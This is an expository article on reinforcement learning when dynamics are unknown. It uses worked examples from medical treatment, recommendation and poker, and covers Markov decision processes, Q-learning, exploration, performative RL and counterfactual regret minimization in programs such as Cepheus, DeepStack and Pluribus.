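# Reinforcement learning without known dynamics: medical treatment, online recommendation and poker

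## Sequential decisions and how reinforcement learning approaches them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequential decisions, in which a person or program acts repeatedly and each action affects both the immediate result and the situation the next action starts from. A doctor adjusts a patient's treatment from day to day. A video site picks a clip, which influences what the viewer does next. A poker player bets, sees how the opponents respond and bets again. None of these decision makers starts with a reliable account of how the world will respond, so a good rule for acting has to come from experience. That experience can be practice games, records of past patients or viewers, or trials on the people concerned.

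Supervised learning uses examples labeled with the right answer, such as scans with a diagnosis, but sequential decisions come without such labels. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) use the running example of a doctor, who sees what the chosen treatment did but never what the other treatments would have done. Actions therefore determine which data exist. They also have delayed effects, so a treatment that looks worse today may leave better options for tomorrow.

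### The Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the present situation, described fully enough to predict what may follow. An *action* is what the decision maker does in that state. The *dynamics* are the rule, usually probabilistic, by which the state changes after each action; P(s′ | s, a) denotes the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. After each step the decision maker receives a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A *trajectory* is one recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards, for example from a hospital stay or a hand of poker.

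Together these make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define it by its states, actions, dynamics, rewards, discount factor and horizon (the number of decisions to make). "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. This assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because the state can always include the relevant history, though that makes the state larger.

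The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time. Often later rewards count for less, and the return from now on is then

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the learner has a mild reason to hurry. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the whole process stops at the next step. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally, which causes no trouble when the number of decisions is fixed.

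Since the dynamics are random, the same policy can produce different returns each time it is followed. The *value* of a state under a policy, V(s), is the average return from that state onwards. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Action values are convenient because an agent that knows those of the optimal policy can act optimally by picking the action with the largest value in each state.

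### Two drugs and two decisions

In an invented example, a doctor has two drugs for an illness and time for at most two treatments. Drug A cures the patient with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves them treatable. Drug B cures with probability 0.6 and otherwise kills. A cure earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. Rewards are not discounted, so the value of a policy is the probability that the patient recovers.

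With one decision left, B is the better choice because its probability of curing the patient is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for A. A doctor who reasons the same way with two decisions left will give B immediately and cure 60 percent of patients. Giving A first is better because it cures half the patients and the doctor can then give B to the other half, for a total cure rate of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

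Dynamic programming finds this without comparing whole plans. The method starts at the last decision, works out the best action there, records its value, and then steps back one decision and treats that recorded value as the worth of arriving there:

V(s) with t decisions left = the largest, over actions a, of R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) with t − 1 left

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states. The calculation for a treatable patient follows.

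| Decisions left | Value of giving A now | Value of giving B now | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.6 | A |
| 3 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.6 | A |

Working backwards is valid because of what the mathematician Richard Bellman called the principle of optimality: in an optimal policy, whatever the first decision was and wherever it led, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the resulting state. With ten states, two actions and ten decisions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies that fix one action for each state and step, but the backward pass needs only 200 action values. If the process has no last decision, repeating the same update over all states still converges when γ is below 1. Murphy notes that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps cut it at least a hundredfold. The method becomes impractical when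 there are too many states, and twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient already produce more than a million.

The recommendation depends on the rewards and discount factor the designer chooses as well as on the drugs. If death scores −1 instead of 0, the value of B with one decision left drops to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and A becomes the right drug at every stage. A discount factor below one third would put B first again. Buffet and colleagues observe that someone has to specify the reward function even when the learner does not know it.

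The example also assumes that a failure of drug A reveals nothing about the patient. Suppose instead that half of all patients respond well to A and are cured with probability 0.8, while the other half resist it and are cured with probability 0.2, and that no test tells the two groups apart. Drug A still cures half of all new patients. But among those it has failed to cure, resistant patients outnumber the others by four to one, so a second dose works with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. "Treatable" no longer describes the situation fully, because the chance of a cure also depends on the patient's type, which the doctor cannot see.

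A problem like this is a *partially observed* Markov decision process. The decision maker receives observations that depend on the state but do not fully reveal it, as when a poker player sees the bets but not the opponent's cards. The best policy chooses actions using a *belief state*, a probability for each possible hidden state, which Bayes' rule updates after every observation. In the drug example, the belief that the patient is resistant rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after one failure. Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. The usual substitutes, which Murphy describes, are to treat the last few observations as the state or to use a neural network with a memory that summarises the past.

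### When the probabilities are unknown

All the calculations so far used the cure rates. A doctor who doesn't know them could try each drug on ten patients and count the recoveries. For drug A, whose true rate is 0.5, the count will fall between three and seven in about 89 percent of such trials, so roughly one trial in nine suggests a cure rate of 0.2 or less, or of 0.8 or more. The comparison between the drugs is even less reliable. A, the worse drug, cures more patients than B in about a quarter of such trials, and the two tie in another 16 percent. The higher of the two observed rates averages 0.65, although neither drug's true rate exceeds 0.6, because picking the drug with the higher observed rate partly selects for luck. Reducing the chance of a reversed ranking to about 2 percent would take some 200 patients per drug.

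In this example, mistakes about the cure rates do less harm than mistakes about the dynamics. As long as the doctor knows what happens after a failure, A is the right first treatment whatever the cure rates are, because a failed dose of A only uses up a turn. A doctor who ranks the two cure rates in the wrong order gives A twice, which cures 75 percent of patients instead of 80. But suppose the doctor has both cure rates exactly right and wrongly believes that patients survive a failure of B and remain treatable. Giving B twice then appears to cure 84 percent, so the doctor starts with B and cures only 60 percent.

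One way to handle unknown dynamics, called *model-based* learning, is to estimate them and then plan as before. The learner counts how often each action led to each next state, treats the frequencies as probabilities, and runs dynamic programming on the result. Acting as though the estimated model were true is called certainty equivalence. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call it optimal or nearly optimal in a surprising number of settings. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, warn that it "costs dearly in the early stages of learning". These judgements are compatible because the estimated model is a decent guide with 200 patients per drug but often wrong about which drug is stronger with only ten.

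The alternative is *model-free* learning, which skips the dynamics and learns a policy or its values straight from experience. Its best-known method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The learner keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ × the largest Q(s′, b) over actions b ]

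The bracketed term is the *target*, a new estimate of the action's value. It adds the reward just received to the best value currently recorded for the new state. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the target.

Suppose the table holds 0.5 for giving A with two decisions left. For the last decision, it holds 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 1. A patient receives A and does not recover. The reward is 0, the best entry for the new state is 0.6, and the updated value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.6) = 0.51. The entry rises even though the treatment failed, because the patient can still receive B, which cures six in ten. A recovery would have raised it to 0.55. Since A cures half the time, the target averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Over many patients, the entry moves towards 0.8, the value that dynamic programming produced, without the learner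 needing to estimate the probability that A cures.

Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the optimal action values with probability one if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, keeps a separate entry for each state and action, and shrinks its step sizes slowly enough that their sum is infinite. A step size of 1/n at the nth visit to an entry works. The theorem gives no bound on how many patients this might take. It also doesn't apply to problems with too many states for a table, where a neural network usually replaces the table and the estimates may diverge. Another model-free family, *policy search*, adjusts the policy's own parameters in whatever direction raises the return. Murphy notes that such methods reliably reach a local optimum for many kinds of policy, but that their noisy estimates can make them slow.

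Model-free and model-based methods are less distinct than their names suggest. A learner that stores its experiences can apply the Q-learning update repeatedly to each one. Watkins and Dayan showed that, in the limit of endless replay, this amounts to planning with the model implied by the stored data. Replaying the records of ten patients therefore gives a model-free method no information beyond what those records contain.

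### Exploring, and learning from records

Convergence requires the learner to keep trying actions that look inferior. Trying an action partly to learn what it does is called *exploration*, as opposed to exploiting what one already knows. Foster and Rakhlin use a simple example to show why some exploration is necessary. One option always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 1 with probability ¾ and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average. The learner tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher average so far. With probability ¼, the better option gives nothing on its first trial. Its average is then zero, so the learner never tries it again.

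The simplest remedy, ε-greedy exploration, is to pick a random action some small fraction ε of the time. With two drugs and ε = 0.1, 95 percent of patients get the drug that currently looks best and 5 percent get the other. Both estimates keep improving, but when the current ranking is right, the patients in the smaller group get the worse drug. A more efficient rule is to choose the action whose value could plausibly be highest given the data so far. Uncertain actions then get tried, and clearly bad ones are dropped.

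Random trials can fail badly when rewards depend on a long run of correct actions. Foster and Rakhlin describe a "combination lock", a chain of states in which one of two actions leads onwards, the other ends the attempt, and the only reward lies at the far end. With twenty steps, a learner choosing at random reaches the reward about once in a million attempts. Methods that deliberately steer towards unfamiliar states need far fewer attempts, and the number grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the length of the chain.

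All of this supposes that the learner may act. In *online* reinforcement learning it does, either in the real world or in a simulator, a program that imitates the problem so that mistakes have no real consequences. In *offline* reinforcement learning it has only logged data, meaning records of decisions that somebody else made. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats these as two settings of the problem, and either a model-based or a model-free method can serve in each. Q-learning suits logged data in one respect: its target uses the best next action on record, whatever action actually came next, so it can estimate the value of a policy other than the one that produced the data. (Researchers call such methods *off-policy*.)

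*Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) points out that an offline learner cannot collect new data and correct its mistakes. Suppose that chance makes a drug look better in the records than it is. An online learner will prescribe it, observe the results and revise the estimate, though patients take the overrated drug in the meantime. An offline learner keeps the error and cannot detect it from its own calculations. Actions missing from the records are a worse problem. If a hospital gave every patient drug B at the first visit, its records include no patient who started on drug A, and so none who switched to B after A failed. Any value a program assigns to "A first, then B" therefore comes from its assumptions.

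## What is unknown in treatment, recommendation and poker

"Unknown dynamics" can mean at least four things. The decision maker may not know how likely each change of state is. The present state may be partly hidden. Other people may also be making decisions. And the policy itself may change the dynamics. A remedy for one often does nothing for another. Collecting more records, for example, improves an estimated probability but doesn't reveal an opponent's cards.

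One decision from each field illustrates the differences. A doctor in intensive care must decide whether to raise the dose of a drug that supports a patient's blood pressure. A video site must pick the next clip for a viewer who has just finished one about cooking. A poker player with a middling hand faces a bet in the last round and must call (match the bet) or fold (give up the hand).

### Four kinds of unknown

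The doctor does not know how likely the patient's blood pressure is to recover at each dose, and the site does not know how likely the viewer is to keep watching after each clip. Experience with similar patients or viewers can narrow down these probabilities. The poker player can calculate the probabilities for the cards, because the contents of the deck are known.

In all three problems, part of the state is hidden. The doctor may not know whether an infection or internal bleeding is causing the low blood pressure. The site can't tell whether the viewer wants to cook dinner or pass the time, and the player can't see the opponent's hand. As with the resistant patients in the earlier drug example, the problem stays hard even when every probability is known. Hardt and Recht explain that such problems are so hard to solve exactly because a policy has to allow for every hidden state consistent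 with the observations, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Other agents matter most in poker. In *Bayesian Poker*, Korb, Nicholson and Jitnah (2013) list the opponents' tendencies, such as how often they bluff, as a source of uncertainty separate from the shuffle and the hidden hands. If an opponent's strategy never changes, the game becomes an ordinary Markov decision process for the other player, as Cui and Du (2022) note in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* But real opponents learn, which makes the environment nonstationary, as Farina and Sandholm (2021) point out in *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games*. Probabilities estimated from earlier hands can therefore go out of date. Exploration is also risky because the opponents may react to it.

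The remaining possibility is that the policy changes the dynamics. In an ordinary Markov decision process, actions change the state but the rule for moving between states stays the same. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) instead lets the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy in use. One of its motivating examples is a recommender that changes both who uses a platform and how they use it.

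They give a small numerical example, which can be read as a music service choosing between unfamiliar and familiar songs. Let θ be the share of unfamiliar songs. Each unfamiliar song earns 0.5 − 0.2θ and each familiar one earns 0.5 + 0.2θ, so listeners value familiar songs more when they hear fewer of them. With θ = ¼, unfamiliar songs earn 0.45, familiar ones earn 0.55, and the average is 0.525, the highest possible. A service that retrains on these figures will play only familiar songs, because they earn more. The average then falls to 0.5. Both kinds of song would now earn the same, so further retraining gives no reason to change back.

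Mandal and colleagues call a policy *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the environment it produces, and *performatively optimal* if no other policy does better once the environment has responded. The all-familiar policy is stable, while the one-in-four mix is optimal. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if they add a regularization term (a penalty that prevents abrupt changes in the solution) and the environment responds smoothly enough. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier work in this area reached only stable policies. Environments may also respond slowly. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models dynamics that depend on their own past as well as on the current policy, so data gathered soon after a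 change may be a poor guide to where the environment will settle.

A modeller can sometimes avoid this complication by adding information to the state, such as how many unfamiliar songs a listener has heard lately. That becomes impractical when the response comes from a whole population. Hardt and Recht borrow an example from the economist John Roemer, in which better nets raise the catch of a few randomly chosen fishermen, but giving every fisherman better nets could lead to overfishing and a smaller catch. Platform users affect one another in a similar way, while a medical study can often keep one patient's treatment from affecting another's outcome. Antibiotics are an exception because their widespread use breeds resistant bacteria.

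| What is unknown | Treatment: raise the dose? | Recommendation: which clip? | Poker: call or fold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of change | Response to each dose | Whether the viewer stays | Nothing about the cards |
| Present state | Cause of the low pressure | What the viewer wants now | Opponent's hand |
| Other agents' behaviour | Minor: staff or patient may depart from the plan | Other users and the makers of clips | Opponent's strategy |
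| Change caused by the policy | Usually small | Often large | Large if the opponent adapts |

### Does poker belong?

Someone could object that poker is in the wrong company. The argument runs as follows.

1. Reinforcement learning deals with sequential decisions whose dynamics are unknown.
2. The rules of poker fix the legal bets and the winner of each pot, and a fair shuffle makes every order of the deck equally likely.
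3. The rules and the card probabilities are all there is to the dynamics of poker.
4. The dynamics of poker are therefore known, and finding a good strategy is a matter of calculation.

The first premise is Hardt and Recht's definition, and the second is true. The conclusion also has practical support. *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2022) lists several ways to approximate a *Nash equilibrium* (a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own) when the rules, probabilities and rewards are known, and none of them requires watching an opponent play.

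The third premise is the weak point. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the opponent bets 50, so calling costs 50 and wins 150 if the player has the better hand. The opponent is equally likely to have been dealt a winning hand or a losing one, and always bets the winning ones. If the opponent also bets half of the losing hands, one bet in three is a bluff, and calling gains about 17 chips on average. If the opponent bets only a tenth of the losing hands, one bet in eleven is a bluff, and calling loses about 32 on average. The right decision therefore depends on how often the opponent bluffs, even when the rules and the cards are the same.

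The result of a player's action therefore depends on the opponent's strategy, which the player can't see. Fiegel and colleagues define the probability of moving from one situation to the next by combining chance with the opponent's policy. The player's belief about the hidden cards also depends on the opponent's strategy, because a bet is stronger evidence of a good hand when it comes from someone who rarely bluffs.

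*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) explicitly separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The program starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using and updates it after every hand. When both players show their cards, the probability of the whole hand is the product of the probabilities of the cards, the program's own choices and the opponent's choices. The first two are the same for every candidate strategy, so they cancel, and the update depends only on how well each strategy predicts the opponent's actions. When someone folds, the opponent's cards stay hidden, so the program has to sum over all the hands the opponent could have held. A match against a human may last only two or three hundred hands, so data are scarce, and luck causes large swings. To make the problem manageable, Southey and colleagues assume that the opponent's strategy never changes,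 which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

A defender of the objection can answer that the player doesn't need to know any of this. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. If the players in the example simply show their cards whenever the opponent doesn't bet, the equilibrium strategy is to call two-thirds of bets, which wins about 33 chips per hand on average, however often the opponent bluffs. But a player who knew that the opponent bets half of the weak hands would always call and win 37.5 on average, and one who knew that the opponent bets only a tenth of them would always fold to a bet and win 45. Southey and colleagues therefore call equilibrium play a pessimistic choice, because it is suited to an optimal opponent and human players are not optimal.

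The objection therefore holds for computing an equilibrium, but not for playing well against a particular opponent. Even then, knowing the rules doesn't make an equilibrium easy to compute. Southey and colleagues say two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has around 10¹⁸ states, and Fiegel and colleagues note that the programs that succeeded at large games avoided working through the whole game tree directly. One way to avoid this is to learn from sampled hands.

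Farina and Sandholm also drop the second premise. The standard algorithms for such games need a complete map of the player's decision points, and many also need the payoffs that unplayed moves would have earned. In their setting the player has neither, and discovers each decision point only on reaching it. At every decision point found so far, their algorithm keeps a small learner that assigns a probability to each action. The algorithm plays a game to the end, mixing these probabilities with exploration. Then it works back along the path and updates each learner with the payoff, which it scales up if its own action probabilities made that path unlikely.

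The measure of success is *regret*, the gap between what the player earned and what the best single strategy would have earned over the same games. With high probability, regret after T games grows no faster than T^(3/4), even if the environment responds in the most harmful way possible. Average regret per game therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly, because halving the bound takes sixteen times as many games. In tests on Kuhn and Leduc poker, two very small versions of poker, the algorithm came closer to equilibrium than three established methods, often by a factor of two to four.

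Farina and Sandholm left open whether a faster rate was possible. For two-player games with fixed rules, Fiegel and colleagues later found an algorithm that also starts without knowing the game's structure and needs only four times as many games to halve its error. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of games it needs is at most the theoretical minimum multiplied by the length of the game. *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games with Perfect Recall* (2021) had also treated rewards, probabilities and structure as unknown, and it mentions that chance can be modeled as a player with a policy. *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (2018) covers both poker-like games and sequential medical treatment with one framework, a tree of decisions and observations.

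### Where experience comes from

A poker program can practise in an exact simulator that takes little computing power, because the rules specify how to deal the cards and award the pot. A copy of the program can play the opponent, which is called self-play. Mistakes in practice waste only computing time, while mistakes at a real table can lose the player's or their backers' money.

Recommenders learn from logged data and from live use. Foster and Rakhlin report that methods for choosing one action at a time have been used for news recommendation and mobile health. A poorly chosen clip wastes a minute of the viewer's time and may lose the site a visit. That error is small, but a large site can repeat it millions of times. Mandal and colleagues point out that even in live use, the learner gets data on the new environment after each policy change only from the policy it has just deployed, so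 every round of retraining is an offline problem.

Treatment policies are learned mostly from hospital records, which may not include the clinician's reasons for choosing a treatment, and this can cause confounding. Errors harm the patient, and the harm may be irreversible.

These cases differ more in how safely a system can gain experience than in their subject matter. A phone app that decides when to remind someone to take a walk is a medical application, but it can learn from live use much as a news site does, because a badly timed reminder does little harm.

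A perfect simulator of one patient would reproduce how that patient responds to any course of treatment. In the version of the earlier drug example where half of all patients respond well to drug A and half resist it, giving A and then B cures 80 percent without a simulator. With one, the doctor could give A to the simulated patient a thousand times and see about 800 recoveries if the patient responds well to A, or about 200 if the patient resists it. Patients who respond well would get A twice, and 96 percent of them would recover. The others would get A and then B, and 68 percent would recover. The average, 82 percent, is only slightly better, but nobody would have died while the doctor was finding out how the patient responds to A. Treatment would then be much like poker practice, except that the doctor would still have to decide how to weigh survival against side effects. No such simulator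 exists, and one built from hospital records would have the same gaps as the records.

A poker player with no rulebook and no chance to practise would have to learn from records of other people's games. Cui and Du use a very small game to show what can go wrong. The player can be cautious or bold, and the opponent can resist or yield. In the records, caution earns 0.25 against resistance and 0.5 against yielding, while boldness earns 0.75 against yielding. The records include no case of boldness against resistance. If that combination would earn 0, the equilibrium is for the player to be cautious and the opponent to resist, but if it would earn 1, the equilibrium is for the player to be bold and the opponent to yield. Any number of such records would fit both games equally well. Cui and Du prove that whatever pair of strategies a method recommends, in at least one of the two games the players'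 gains from switching would total at least 0.25.

Like the hospital, this player has to learn from existing records, but those records must cover more. A single decision maker can learn from records that cover the best policy, but *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) explains that a game also requires records of each player departing from equilibrium while the other keeps to it. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) adapts this requirement to games with private information, such as poker. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls the requirement circular, because one would already have to know the equilibrium to check whether the records are good enough to find it.

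## Learning poker through self-play

A poker program can deal itself as many hands as it needs and play both sides, so it seldom has to learn from records of other people's games. But it has to learn a policy that chooses some actions at random. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state. A poker player who does this gives away information, because the opponent can work out which hands lead to which bets.

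### Why good players bluff

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn described a poker game small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player either checks (bets nothing) or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player checks or bets one chip. If the second player bets, the first player folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

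Suppose the first player always opens with a check, and the second player holds the jack. Checking always loses one chip. Betting may make the first player fold a queen, but it loses two chips if the first player calls. How often should the second player bluff?

If the second player never bluffs with a jack, a bet always means a king. The first player can fold every queen to a bet, and the two players break even. If the second player bluffs with every jack, half of the bets that a queen faces are bluffs. Calling with the queen breaks even while folding loses a chip, so the first player calls and wins an average of a sixth of a chip per hand across all deals. The best rate is to bluff with one jack in three. When a queen faces a bet, the other card is then a king three times out of four, and calling loses one chip on average, the same as folding. The second player now wins an average of an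 eighteenth of a chip per hand, whatever the first player does with the queen.

The second player has to choose those jacks at random, because an observant opponent would notice a regular pattern such as every third jack. A strategy that assigns probabilities to actions is a *mixed strategy*. The first player also needs one when holding a queen, because the second player would bluff with every jack if the first player always folded, and would never bluff if the first player always called. In one solution, the first player calls with a queen one third of the time.

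These probabilities can depend only on what a player can see. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) explain in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that an *information set* is a group of states that the player about to act cannot tell apart. In Kuhn poker, for example, a first player who holds the queen could be facing the jack or the king, and these two states form one information set. The game has 12 information sets, because each of the two players has three possible cards and two situations in which to act. A strategy gives the probability of each action at each information set.

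In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the same minimum average result. In Kuhn poker, this is a loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand for the first player and an equal gain for the second, so a player who uses an equilibrium strategy and alternates between going first and second can't lose on average.

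In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy picks each move a third of the time, so it neither wins nor loses on average. But Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* that opponents in more complex games make mistakes that cost them money even against a player who isn't trying to exploit them. Calling a bet with the jack in Kuhn poker is one such mistake.

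### Regret matching

*Regret matching* learns from self-play by keeping a running total of regret for each action and turning the totals into probabilities. This avoids the cycling that can occur with the more obvious method of repeatedly switching to the best reply to the current strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, that method replaces rock with paper, paper with scissors, and scissors with rock.

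The regret for an action is what it would have earned minus what the player earned. In rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper, earning −1. The regret for rock is 0, because that is what the player chose. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. The player then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret so far. The table continues the example for one more round, in which the player happens to choose scissors and loses to rock.

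| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret after rock loses to paper | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Next mix | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret after scissors loses to rock | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Next mix | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Actions with a negative total get probability zero. If no total is positive, the player usually picks at random, though *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) reports that choosing the action with the highest total works better when the totals are only estimates. The player's average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does, so in the long run no single fixed move would have done noticeably better.

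This property leads to an equilibrium when two copies play each other. Suppose the first copy has won an average of u per round, and neither copy's average regret exceeds ε. Then no fixed strategy would have earned the first copy more than u + ε per round against the second copy's moves, so none can earn more than that against the second copy's average strategy. By the same reasoning, no fixed strategy of the second copy can hold the first copy's average strategy below u − ε. When the two average strategies play each other, the first copy's expected winnings lie between these two values, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching. *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (2014) gives this as a theorem. The proof needs a two-player zero-sum game because it uses u for both the first copy's winnings and the second copy's losses.

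The theorem applies to the average strategy, but the current strategy may never settle. For example, a player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors has an average strategy of one third each, even if they never use that mix in any single round.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

A player could in principle treat each complete plan for a poker game as one action and apply regret matching to the plans. In Kuhn poker, each player has only 64 plans that involve no randomness. Leduc hold'em, a slightly larger practice game with six cards, has more than 10⁸⁶, according to Bowling and colleagues. In 2007, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which instead runs a separate regret matcher at every information set.

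1. Both copies start by choosing at random everywhere.
2. For each action a at each information set I, the program computes a *counterfactual value* v(I, a). This is the payoff from taking the action there, summed over the hidden states, with each state weighted by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to it. The player's own earlier choices don't enter the weight, as if the player had been trying to get there.
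3. The regret for the action is v(I, a) minus the average value of the player's current mix at I. The program adds it to the running total R(I, a).
4. The next strategy chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. The program then repeats the calculation from step 2.

In Kuhn poker, a first player who holds the queen and checks may then face a bet. The chance of a queen against a jack is 1/6, and a second player choosing at random bets half the time, so this state has a weight of 1/12. The state with a queen against a king has the same weight. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so its weighted value is 0. Folding loses one chip in both states, so its weighted value is −1/6. The current strategy of calling half the time is worth −1/12. Calling therefore has a regret of 1/12 and folding −1/12, so on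 the next iteration the first player always calls with the queen. The same arithmetic gives a regret of 1/24 for bluffing with the jack after a check, so the second player now always bluffs with the jack. Both players now do these things too often, but each player's change alters the other's regrets in later iterations, and their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* notes that a player's total regret is never greater than the sum of the counterfactual regrets. If the regret at each decision grows slowly, so does the total, which is why separate learners at separate decisions can produce a good overall strategy. The bound on average regret is proportional to one over the square root of the number of iterations, so halving it takes four times as many iterations, although CFR converges much faster in practice. CFR's memory use grows in proportion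 to the number of information sets, while efficient versions of the earlier method, linear programming, needed memory that grew with the square of that number.

### From Cepheus to ReBeL

Cepheus, a program from the University of Alberta, used this method to solve two-player *limit* Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Bowling and colleagues used a variant called CFR+, which resets negative regret totals to zero, so an action that once looked bad can be chosen again as soon as it proves useful. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines. An opponent who played perfectly against the resulting strategy would win so little that a lifetime of hands could not reliably distinguish the strategy from an exact solution.

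Poker researchers measure results per hand in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Folding every hand loses 750 of these units per hand, and professionals regard a win of 50 as sizable. Cepheus won about 170 per hand over 3.6 million hands against visitors to its website. Against the strongest fifth of the regular visitors, it won 87.

The *no-limit* game, in which players choose how much to bet, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to store in a table. Earlier programs solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. One of them, Claudico, lost to professionals by 91 units per hand in 2015.

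Chess programs avoid computing a complete strategy by looking a few moves ahead and estimating the value of each position they reach. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows why this doesn't carry over directly to games with hidden information, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any result involving scissors counts double. The equilibrium is to play rock and paper 40 percent of the time each and scissors 20 percent. Against an opponent who plays this way, every move has an expected value of zero, so a program that looks only one move ahead can't find the right proportions from those values. In hidden-information games such as poker, the value of a position depends on how likely the player was to reach it with each possible hand.

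*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to include this information. Whenever the program has to act, it uses CFR to compute a new strategy for the current situation. For this it keeps one list of the probabilities that it would have reached this point with each hand it could hold, and another that estimates what each possible opposing hand is worth to the opponent. The calculation stops a few actions ahead, where a neural network estimates the value of every hand for both players from the pot, the public cards and the probabilities of the hands. The researchers trained the main networks on 11 million randomly generated situations that they had already solved, some with the help of an earlier network.

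In late 2016, 33 professionals played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won an average of 492 units per hand. After a statistical correction for luck, the average was 486, more than 20 standard deviations above zero. Only 11 players finished the 3,000 hands each had been asked to play. Against those 11, DeepStack won an estimated 394 units per hand, and its wins over ten of them were statistically significant.

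Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, defeated four specialists in the two-player game in January 2017. It played the early part of each hand from a strategy for a simplified game, then computed a more detailed strategy once the rest of the hand was short enough to solve to the end. It won an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard deviation of 39.

Its successor, Pluribus, played six-player no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm computed its basic strategy, or blueprint, in eight days on one 64-core server, which they estimated would cost about $144 in cloud computing. They used a form of CFR that samples hands instead of working through the whole game. After the first betting round, Pluribus usually searches for a better strategy than the blueprint. The search lets every player switch among four ways of continuing: the blueprint and versions of it that lean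 towards folding, calling or raising. A strategy that relies too heavily on one style scores badly because some opponent can switch to a style that beats it. Before acting, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, because opponents would fold to a player who bet only with the best hands.

Pluribus won 48 units per hand, with a standard error of 25, over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won 32 units per hand, with a standard error of 15. These results are weaker evidence than DeepStack's. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 for the first experiment from a one-tailed test, which tests only for a win. The two-tailed test used for DeepStack would give slightly more than 0.05.

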